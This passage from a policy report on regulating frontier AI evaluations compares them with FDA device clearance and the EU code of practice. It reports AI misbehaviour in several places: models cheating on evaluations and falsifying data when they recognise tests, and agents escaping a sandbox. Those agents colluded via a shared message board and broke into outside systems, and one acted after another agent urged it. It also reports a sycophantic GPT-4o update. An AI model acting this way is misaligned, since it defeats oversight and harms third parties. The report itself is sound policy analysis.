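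AISI's remedy is to report a curve showing how success changes with the computing budget, and to keep raising the budget until the curve flattens. A rule could require this, though it costs more and works best where a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking. On a benchmark of health questions, a larger budget made little difference. The cost is easier to justify if evaluators run cheap tests first. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that the EU code already makes more extensive evaluations depend on the results of lighter ones.

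The remedy is less obvious where people do the task with a model's help. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. More practice might help, but nobody knows how much practice a determined attacker would have.

Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each of the five models AISI examined tried to get around the rules. An evaluator who doesn't read the records may mistake cheating for capability. For a regulator, overestimating a capability is usually less dangerous than underestimating it, though the cheating may itself be evidence about loss of control.

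### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research had found its results for Claude 4.6 unreliable because the model recognised the tests. It later ran six sets of tests on Astra. At one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra often recognised the test and Apollo had little time.

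Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 recognised tests at a significant rate and did not always say so. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models did.

OpenAI probably has the best reply so far, which is to build the test from real use. When it replayed coding tasks, Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 percent of runs. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than its predecessor after OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown such signs. When a judge model was given a real record and a replayed one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the replay 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

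This works for ordinary office tasks. It is much less useful for rare and dangerous situations, which hardly appear in past records. Recognising a test also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave harmlessly. AISI points out that, in earlier security incidents, models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then took real actions outside their assigned task. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation by showing that the model recognised the simulation.

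### Tests that models outgrow

AISI's set of short cyber tasks is close to saturated. Even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. In the Astra system card, OpenAI retired two of its tests of resistance to hidden instructions because recent models had saturated them.

How much saturation matters for a rule depends on what the rule uses the test for. If a model solves every task in a set of realistic attacks, the regulator knows the model is capable and can require safeguards, even though the set is no longer useful for ranking the best models. Saturation is a bigger problem for tests of safeguards, because a test that every model passes can no longer show which models would fail under a harder attack.

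The usual remedy is to build harder tests. Astra solved 38 percent of Irregular's set, so that set can still measure improvement. But difficulty is hard to predict. Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges Irregular had labelled "hard" and only 30 percent of those labelled "medium". A pass mark tied to those labels would have relied on partly wrong predictions of difficulty.

### Attackers who adapt

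Tests of safeguards often use a fixed list of attacks, but real attackers adapt and can try many times. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted such attacks 99.79 percent of the time. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks of its own and allowed 15 attempts at each scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

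Even plain rewording affects how safely models respond. Emmerson and colleagues found that models scored 14 to 37 points lower when only the worst response to each item counted than they did on average. Some of this gap is due to chance, since a model that gave a safe answer 90 percent of the time at random would be safe on all five versions of an item only 59 percent of the time. But an unsafe answer is equally useful to an attacker whether it came from chance or from well-chosen wording.

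A better test gives attackers a set number of attempts and lets them adapt as they go. OpenAI now reports results this way for conversations with an adaptive automated attacker. With a limit of 20 attempts, for example, a model passes only if it gives no dangerous help in any of them. OpenAI also keeps some attackers out of training to see whether the model has learned to resist new ones.

This fits the earlier idea of a pass mark based on an attacker's effort. The testing needs to be repeated often because attack methods also improve. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could find general ways past even the best-defended systems.

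### Developers who test their own models

Most of the results on Astra come from OpenAI or testers to whom OpenAI gave access. The company published some unflattering findings, including AISI's. It also corrected its health scores 19 days after release because of a mistake in the original tests. Even an honest developer chooses which tests to run and can make errors that outsiders cannot see.

Outside testers often work under severe limits. Apollo had three days with Astra, whereas the EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo also could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with an older model's. With more time, Apollo might have reached firmer conclusions.

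OpenAI's simulation and AISI's produced opposite rankings, which is the best argument for outside testing. Both results could be correct, but a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's would have had a much more favorable impression. A reasonable remedy is for a public body to design at least one test for each hazard, keep the details from developers, and run it with enough time and access. The public body could test open models without the developers' permission.

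Public testers need strong security of their own, as AISI's incident shows. They also know less than the developer about how a model works. Their tests usefully supplement the developer's but could hardly replace them.

### Which entries could go into a rule today

| Hazard | Best evidence in 2026 | Missing step | Could a rule include it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attacks on simulated networks and real software | Active defenders; number of attackers | Yes, if the regulator updates the tests often |
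| Chemical and biological weapons | Laboratory uplift trial; expert questions | Materials, a dangerous agent and its release | Partly: a test of safeguards, but no pass mark for uplift |
| Loss of control | Simulated temptations; replays of real tasks | From overstepping to an agent that people can't stop | Only as a duty to test, with some results that count as failures |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion experiments | From one conversation to a population | No, beyond a duty to measure and report |

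An entry for cyberattack could be the most similar to the kettle's. It could name several simulated networks, set a minimum number of tokens and attempts, and require strong safeguards for any model that completes one of the networks. An outside team with a fixed budget would then attack those safeguards. The entry should not treat failure to complete the networks as proof of safety, since a model that fails ten times could still have a success rate of about one in four.

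For chemical and biological weapons, the evidence on uplift is weak. A regulator could not responsibly set a limit of "less than a 50 percent increase" when the best trial available could not have reliably detected an increase of that size. Safeguards are easier to test, because experts can judge whether an answer that got past them would have helped an attacker. A rule could require that test for every model with strong scores in biology, without waiting for proof that novices benefit. The case is weaker for radiological and nuclear weapons, for which there is no comparable public trial.

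The evidence on loss of control supports a one-sided rule, in which failing a test can delay a model's release but passing it does not establish that the model is safe. If a model attacks outside systems after clear instructions to stay away from them, that is a good reason to delay its release, even if the attack happened in a simulation. The absence of such attacks is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have recognised the test or might have behaved differently in another one.

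Manipulation has been studied in the largest experiments of the four hazards, but it has the least clear standard for an acceptable result. A regulator could require every developer to run the same persuasion experiment and report how accurate the model's claims were. After a few years, the results would show whether models were becoming more persuasive and less truthful. They would not show at what point these changes would endanger an election, so any threshold set now would be little more than a guess.

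## When earlier evidence still counts for a changed model

Even a good test covers only one version of a model, with the tools and settings the testers gave it, and developers change all of these within months. If a regulator demanded complete new evidence after every change, even harmless updates would take weeks, but if old results stood indefinitely, the regulator would soon be relying on tests of a product nobody uses any more.

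The FDA can clear a new medical device by comparing it with an old one, or approve future changes to a device in advance, along with the tests they must pass. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models has a comparison rule much like the FDA's.

### Clearance by comparison

Nearly all medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the maker notifies the agency at least 90 days before selling the device and names a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. The criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) require the new device to have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology can differ if this doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA finds the two substantially equivalent, the new device goes into the predicate's class and must meet the same requirements. If not,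 it goes into class III.

This saves a lot of repeated testing, but it shows only that the new device is about as safe as the old one. The FDA may have cleared the old one by comparison too, so the last real evidence of safety can be several generations back. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) studies how small differences add up along such a chain. It traces the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, and finds a network of 50 devices in 15 product categories, including ordinary forceps and a 1981 machine that destroys tissue by freezing it.

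They also describe a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined features of three earlier devices. Because each earlier device seemed safe, the maker could sell the combination without a clinical trial. The maker later had to recall the implant because it shed particles.

Many later devices can descend from one that was poorly documented. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at 11 surgical meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices. Two were on the market before the 1976 device law, and six had no summary in the FDA's database. The makers of the other three reported laboratory tests but gave no details. None of the 11 had clinical data on public record.

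*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA* in January 2023, covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Makers had recalled 11.4 percent of them by the end of 2020. Devices with three or more predicates under recall were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices with none, though fewer than 1 percent of devices had that many. Recalls were also more common among devices that cited more predicates or newer ones.

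*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covered only Class I recalls, the most serious kind, which involve a high probability of serious harm or death. Devices cleared on the basis of a predicate with such a recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves. FDA rules still allow makers to use these predicates.

These figures don't show that comparing a device with an earlier one, its predicate, is worse than full review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recalls. The FDA reserves full approval for the most dangerous products, so neither ratio is a fair measure of that procedure. It is safer to conclude that a predicate's known defects are a warning about the devices cleared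 by comparison with it.

Some AI medical devices have been cleared by comparison with quite different earlier devices, known as predicates. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, makers of AI devices cleared in 2024 relied on 141 main predicates, 50 of which did not use AI. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* identifies three intensive-care products whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

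### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device, as it did for the imaging software in its 2026 order. The maker can then make the planned changes without seeking approval again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the 2025 version keeps. In these, the maker describes each change, explains how the change will be developed and tested (including the pass marks), and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA wants the plan to cover a small number of specific changes, which must keep the device within its intended use.

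The pass marks can be concrete. Fibresolve is a program that reads chest scans for signs of a lung-scarring disease, and its first version used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the company that makes Fibresolve, tested a second version that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. Under the plan, the new version had to detect more than 30 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80 percent of those without it. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version on either measure.

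| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program detects | 41.0 percent | 44.6 percent | 30 percent |
| Patients without it whom the program clears | 86.6 percent | 88.0 percent | 80 percent |

Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, and the second passed. Given the statistical uncertainty, the second may be no better than the first, but the plan required only that it not be much worse.

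Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised prevents small losses from adding up. If each new version had to match only the one before it, three updates that each lost 4 points would take detection from 41 to 29 percent without any of them exceeding the 10-point limit. U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* applies the same idea to competitors, who may use only the version from before the planned changes as a predicate, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission.

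A plan does not cover what the company did not anticipate. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains a patient monitor to make it more sensitive and finds that the monitor can now predict a crisis. The company needs a new submission before it can add this to the monitor's stated uses. In another, a company makes exactly the change it planned but has to measure the results against a different standard. It also needs a new submission. If a company departs from its plan and sells the device anyway, the FDA can seize it.

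The monitor example would not apply well to a chatbot. A hospital is unlikely to use a prediction that the monitor doesn't display, but if a chatbot becomes better at planning cyberattacks, its users can use that ability whether or not the developer advertises it.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the code that the European Commission published lets a company rely partly on an earlier model's assessment. It calls the earlier one a safe reference model. The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyber offence. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

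1. The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. There is no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable ground to think it has risen.

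If a company's new model qualifies for a given risk, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, and after release it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model to study it. If the model qualifies for every risk on the company's list, the company also doesn't have to update its report to the AI Office every six months. It still has to assess the model itself before release.

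The company must also know the reference model well, which the code assumes if the company built it, and have no reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The reference model must either have been through the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The second option resembles the FDA's treatment of devices sold before 1976, since a model can become a reference without being assessed under the code. This probably does little harm at the frontier, because a new model that scores no higher than one from mid-2025 is well behind the best models.

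The greater danger is gradual drift, because the code doesn't clearly stop a company from using each new model as the reference for the next. If five models in a row each scored 2 points higher than the last, and the company dismissed each increase as minor, the fifth would score 10 points above the only model outsiders had tested. A rule like the American one, which requires every comparison to use a fully reviewed version, would prevent this.

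The code is stricter than device law about references that turn out to be unsafe. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to do everything it skipped for the new model. That is a long time for a model the company may replace sooner. The company must also update its report when its reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold, but the only deadline is "a reasonable amount of time".

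### Same scores, new tools

Suppose a company releases a new model that scores the same as its predecessor on biology questions. The old model could only chat, but the new one comes with software for designing genetic sequences and can use ten times as much computing on each answer.

| Condition | What the company finds | Does it catch the change? |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different scenario | Its old scenario already had a novice asking for help with a pathogen | Perhaps not |
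| Benchmark scores no higher | The scores are equal | No |
| No known difference that raises the risk | It added the tools and the computing itself | Yes, if it considers what they make possible |

The benchmark condition could miss the change even if the company tests the model with its new tools, as the code instructs. A quiz mostly measures what a model knows, and tools may help little with that. In AISI's tests, a bigger computing budget likewise made little difference on health questions.

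The scenario condition depends on how broadly the company wrote its scenario. If it wrote "a novice gets help with a pathogen", the tools make that scenario more likely to succeed without adding a new one. A more detailed scenario, in which the novice gets stuck at the design stage, would show the difference.

The remaining condition, on known differences, lists capabilities, tendencies and safeguards but omits "affordances", a category that elsewhere in the code includes tools and computing power. A company could argue that its model has the same capabilities as before and only better tools or more computing power. That argument should fail under the catch-all about other reasonable grounds, but adding "affordances" to the list would settle the matter.

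A better comparison would give both models a long practical task, each with the tools and budget its customers get. If the old model produced a workable plan in 10 of 100 attempts and the new one in 35, their equal quiz scores would no longer matter much.

### Changes the developer does not make

The FDA's plans work largely because a device maker controls most changes to its device. With a general-purpose model, people outside the company that built it make many of the changes that affect what it does, and some of those changes leave the model itself unmodified.

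In AISI's recent cyber tests, the best models could reliably complete tasks about seven times as long when given 20 times as many tokens per task, with no change to the models themselves. A customer willing to pay for the extra computing could get a similar gain long after the developer had finished its tests. Under the code, companies should leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, but the code doesn't specify its size. A gain this large suggests that a small margin would be of little use.

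Customers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. The models trained to sound warm made more errors but scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so they would probably have met the code's benchmark condition.

The software around a model, called scaffolding, raises a different problem. A developer can test its model with the best scaffolding available on release day, but someone may write better scaffolding a month later. The new scaffolding might let a model keep notes or check its own work, and every model that works with it could improve immediately.

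Agents that work together are even harder to test. One agent might look for flaws in a company's network while a second writes the attack and a third checks it. If they run on models from three developers, each developer sees only part of the job, and each part may look harmless. The code lists interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, but Appendix 2 compares one model with only one other.

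FDA guidance asks device makers whether they have a plan for rolling back a bad update, but an AI developer can't roll back openly released weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It usually can't see what those people do with them, either. Its assessment before release therefore has to allow for changes others could make later, including training that removes the safeguards. The code requires safeguards that can withstand such attacks, taking account of how the company releases the model.

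### When to test again

There is a reasonable case for testing after every change. Nobody can be sure a change is minor without measuring its effects, and the warm models show that even a change of tone can matter. Testing each version would also stop small changes from adding up unnoticed.

Retesting after every update would be slow, though. A company that updated its model every two weeks would need 26 evaluations a year for each hazard. At the code's 20 business days each, they would take 520 business days, and a year has only about 250. The company could employ two or three teams per hazard, but each update would still wait four weeks. Some updates would be repairs, and if someone found a way past the filters against weapons requests, users could keep exploiting it while evaluators tested the fix.

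As a compromise, the code has companies run lighter tests at trigger points, such as a set date, a new group of users or an increase in computing per answer. They must repeat the full assessment if the model's abilities, tools or uses change materially. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

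This structure is sensible, but the company chooses the trigger points and decides what counts as material. A regulator could set some of the triggers itself. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Any update | Automated tests within hours |
| A repair to a safeguard | Immediate release, then a test of the repair |
| A new tool that can act outside the chat window | Full assessment of the hazards it affects |
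| Four times the computing budget per task | Full assessment of cyber offence and loss of control |
| A score 5 points above the last fully assessed version | Full assessment of that hazard |
| Publication of the weights | Full assessment of every hazard, including after further training |
| Six months since the last full assessment | Full assessment with the best methods then available |

Companies would have a reason to stop just short of a trigger, for example by raising the budget 3.9-fold. Measuring from the last fully assessed version limits this, because even a small second increase would reach the trigger.

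Triggers tied to the developer's own actions would still miss improvements made by others. A public body such as AISI could test widely used models every few months with the best public scaffolding and a large amount of compute. If a model did much better than in its developer's last assessment, the developer would have to repeat that assessment, even if it had not changed the model.

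## How rules can cover hazards that nobody listed

Retesting a changed model covers only hazards that someone has already listed. Several of the best-known recent failures involved hazards that companies had not listed or that nobody had connected to a test.

### Why the list stays incomplete

The argument that no list can be complete starts from three features of general-purpose models:

1. Nobody fixes their uses in advance.
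2. They gain abilities and habits that their developers did not design.
3. Some harms arise only when several systems interact.

If all of this is true, a committee that lists hazards before release will probably miss some, and a model can pass every test for the listed hazards and still hurt people.

The point about uses is correct but doesn't prove much on its own, because many uses can share the same hazard. Nobody could list everything people do with electricity, but shock and fire account for most of the ways it hurts them. A committee can always cover more uses by making an entry broader, such as "harm to mental health" or even just "harm", but this leaves testers with less idea of what to measure. The argument therefore applies to lists specific enough to attach a test to each entry.

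Researchers disagree about how suddenly new abilities appear. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from how testers score models. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy per step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 60 percent. Tracking the individual steps would have shown steady progress, which helps with forecasting if testers already know which steps to track. But many real attacks also work only if every step does, so the danger can still grow quickly.

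The evidence on combinations is recent. OpenAI has described a test by AISI in which GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another lab's agent had left in public. Neither developer could have found this by testing only its own model. Testing every combination is impossible, since just 50 models and tools form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Drug regulators have the same problem, and they have makers study how a new drug affects a few enzymes that break down many others, rather than run a trial of every pair. AI testers could similarly focus on the places where agents can leave each other messages or pick up passwords.

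Someone could accept all this and still object that a few severe hazards account for most of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four listed hazards make up 90 percent of the expected harm and that safeguards prevent a third of that harm. Raising the share prevented to two thirds would prevent another 30 percent of the total, while eliminating every unlisted hazard would prevent only 10 percent.

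This is a good reason to spend most of a testing budget on the listed hazards. But the 90 percent is a guess, and nobody can estimate the share of a hazard that nobody has thought of. The reply also works better for catastrophes than for ordinary consumer protection. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so it doesn't cover the death of one teenager.

### Companion chatbots and minors

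Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character in conversations that can go on for months. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October.

No list of hazards then in force in the United States required the company to test for this. Later lists cover it only in part. The EU AI Act prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it does not require companies to test for such exploitation before sale, and Annex III does not list companionship as a high-risk use. The EU's code of practice gives public mental health as an example of a risk to consider, but the code applies only to the most advanced models, and a companion service may run on a smaller one.

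The standard from the Standardization Administration of China comes closest. It lists endangering someone's physical or mental health as a risk. If a service is suitable for minors, the provider must also let guardians limit its use, for example by capping the time a child spends on it.

Even so, the Chinese test would probably have missed the problem. It requires only 20 questions on this risk, and graders judge individual answers, each of which may look harmless. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A better test would simulate weeks of messages from a distressed teenager and have graders judge the whole conversation.

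At least one regulator had already recognized the hazard. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered another companion service, Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to minors. But the order came under privacy law and covered one product. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, 20 months after the boy's death. Among other things, the law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

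### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they told it, including plainly bad plans. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

By OpenAI's own account, the update did well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement.

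OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework ten days before the update. The new version dropped persuasion, the category closest to flattery, and none of its three tracked areas covered flattery. The EU's code was still a draft, and the final version does not mention flattery either. China issued its standard on the same day as the update. Under that standard, praising a dangerous decision might count as endangering someone's health, but a model that flattered people about their essays and business ideas would pass easily.

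Testing for flattery would have taken little effort. A tester can show a model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. Researchers had published tests of this kind by 2023. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already prohibited flattery, and some of its staff were studying the problem. But none of its pre-release tests measured flattery, so its only evidence against the favourable numbers was a few testers' unease.

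### Agents that left their test environments

Companies test an agent's hacking skills in a sandbox meant to isolate it from other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox during such a test and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and had not applied its usual filters.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents with separate tasks started to work together. They used a software service they could all reach as a message board, shared what they had found, and divided up the work. Most were trying to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents refused to join in. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then took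 it after another agent told it to.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Anthropic's models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left them connected. The oldest of the three models involved carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

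Cyberattack was the best-covered hazard. It was on OpenAI's list, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already at the High level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. The EU's code covers cyber offence and loss of control, and lists collusion between AI models as a source of risk. China's list includes none of these.

The listed test did not prevent the harm because it was the test that led to it. OpenAI was measuring whether its agents could break into software, and found that they could. Nobody had taken the danger of the test itself seriously enough. The code's full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, but OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage.

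A test of the agents' behaviour might have given a warning. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during these tasks. The attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI has since concluded that it needs an approach beyond its current Preparedness Framework.

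### Catch-all entries and open-ended tests

In all three cases, somebody had foreseen the hazard or something close to it. A regulator had worried about companion chatbots, researchers had measured flattery, and the drafters of the EU's code had thought of colluding models. This makes the incompleteness argument less discouraging, because it is easier to get a known hazard tested than to imagine an unknown one. It is also a reason to judge each remedy by whether it gets someone to test known hazards.

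China's list has four catch-all entries: other content that the law prohibits, other discrimination, other commercial violations, and other infringements of people's rights. The provider must write at least 140 test questions for these four, so it has to decide what "other" means. It might add questions about accents or physical appearance. The monthly updates let the provider cover a newly noticed hazard without waiting for an amendment to the standard.

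But the provider also decides what to leave out. A catch-all works better in the household appliance standard, which lets a tester fail a product for an unlisted danger. The Chinese test also covers only what a model generates, so it would miss an agent that quietly broke into another company's servers.

The code that the European Commission published requires open-ended testing to reveal unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities, but only as part of analysing risks that the company has already identified. Testers studying cyber offence might discover a new kind of attack, but they do not have to look for flattery unless the company has identified it as a risk.

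A regulator could address unlisted hazards by reserving some testing time, perhaps two of the code's 20 days, for outside testers who choose what to examine. The company would have to answer their concerns in writing before release. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was overruling testers who thought something was off about GPT-4o.

Regulators also need people to look for new hazards. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following frontier developments and working out what they meant for the Office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

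### Incident reports that feed the list

Even the best search will miss some hazards until they cause harm. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a system for reporting harmful events, since even perfectly designed policies can't prevent every serious harm. They add that existing regulators could deal with some of the problems the system uncovers without new powers over AI.

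The EU's code already has reporting deadlines, which run from the day a company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

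The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, and what the company plans to do. A final report, including a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. Companies must consider serious incidents and near misses when they next draw up their list of risks, so a reported incident can lead to a new entry on that list.

The reporting deadlines are strict, but they help only after someone notices an incident. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April 2026, and the company found it in late July, so even a report on the day of discovery would have come three months late. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed anything. For tests of dangerous abilities, a duty to review the records within a few days would probably achieve more than a shorter reporting deadline.

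Near misses also deserve more attention. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't grasp what that meant. They fixed the immediate faults and the tests resumed. Under the code, a company can be required to update its Model Report after a near miss, but a near miss does not start any of the deadlines in the table.

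Flattery would be the hardest of the three cases to detect this way. Few people report a chatbot for flattering them, and someone who makes a bad decision with its encouragement may never blame the chatbot.

### A small safety case

In a safety case, a company has to defend a claim about safety as a whole, so it can't consider only the hazards on a list. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that regulators could require a safety case before a company deploys a new frontier system, and Anthropic's policy now relies on similar arguments.

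Suppose a company wants to run a hacking test like the ones that went wrong in 2026. Its top claim is that the test will not harm anyone outside the company. It divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. It also lists possible defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or its evidence misleading. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
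|---|---|---|
| The agents can't reach the internet | An outside team tried to get out for two weeks and failed | The agents find a flaw that the team missed, or someone leaves a connection open |
| An agent that got out would leave other people's systems alone | No attacks in 500 simulated escapes | An agent takes real systems for part of the exercise |
| Staff would stop an escaped agent in time | They succeeded in 19 of 20 drills | Nobody has switched on the monitoring for this test |
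| The test can't cause harm in any other way | Outside experts spent a week looking for other routes | They overlooked one |

The company can respond to a defeater with better evidence, a safer test or a more modest claim. It can deal with an open connection by checking every environment just before the test. This check can't rule out an unknown flaw, so the company has to rely more on the agents' behaviour and on its staff.

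The argument also has to explain how the sub-claims fit together, because a reviewer who checks each row separately would miss failures that tend to happen together. Suppose isolation fails in one test in 20, an escaped agent attacks something one time in 10, and staff react too slowly to one attack in 10. If these failures are independent, one test in 2,000 causes harm. But an agent that is good enough to escape may also be good at avoiding detection and more likely to ignore its limits. If each of the other two protections fails half the time after an escape, one test in 80 causes harm.

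Unlisted hazards belong in the last row. Its claim is the weakest in the table, but the company has to make it, and a reviewer can ask how hard anyone looked for such hazards. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model acting on the false assumption that it was in a simulation published malicious software on a real public site, and 15 systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model had no information about. An expert who had spent a week asking who else the test could affect might have thought of this kind of harm.

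The EU's code has a partial equivalent. A company must state in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for calling the risks acceptable would no longer hold.

### The Nimrod review

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them start from the conclusion. The company wants to release the product, so its staff look for evidence that it is safe and may well find some.

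The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. Instead, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over its part with around 40 percent of the hazards still open.

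Defenders of safety cases can answer that this was a bad one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, went further in 2011 and argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. A regulator could pay an independent team to find defeaters and refuse to accept the case until the company had answered them.

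Other methods do not remove the bias either. Boeing had to meet a specific requirement for the 787's battery and still relied on a convenient assumption about short circuits. With a written argument, others can at least see the assumption and challenge it.

These replies are convincing as long as the reviewer has enough time, knowledge and authority to reject the case. Those conditions are hard to meet with frontier AI, because the company knows far more about the model than anyone else and wants to release it within weeks. The bias is also likely to do more damage where the evidence is thin. A safety case therefore works better alongside specific tests than in place of them.

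### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett and colleagues offer a way to combine broad duties with specific ones. They compare a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers and police can easily tell whether someone has broken the limit, but 70 may be too fast in fog. The broad duty covers fog, ice and any other hazard, but it leads to more arguments about what was reasonable.

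For frontier AI, they recommend that lawmakers start mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely watch how companies comply, and governments would urgently hire people who can judge the results. As good practices emerged, regulators would turn more of the principles into rules.

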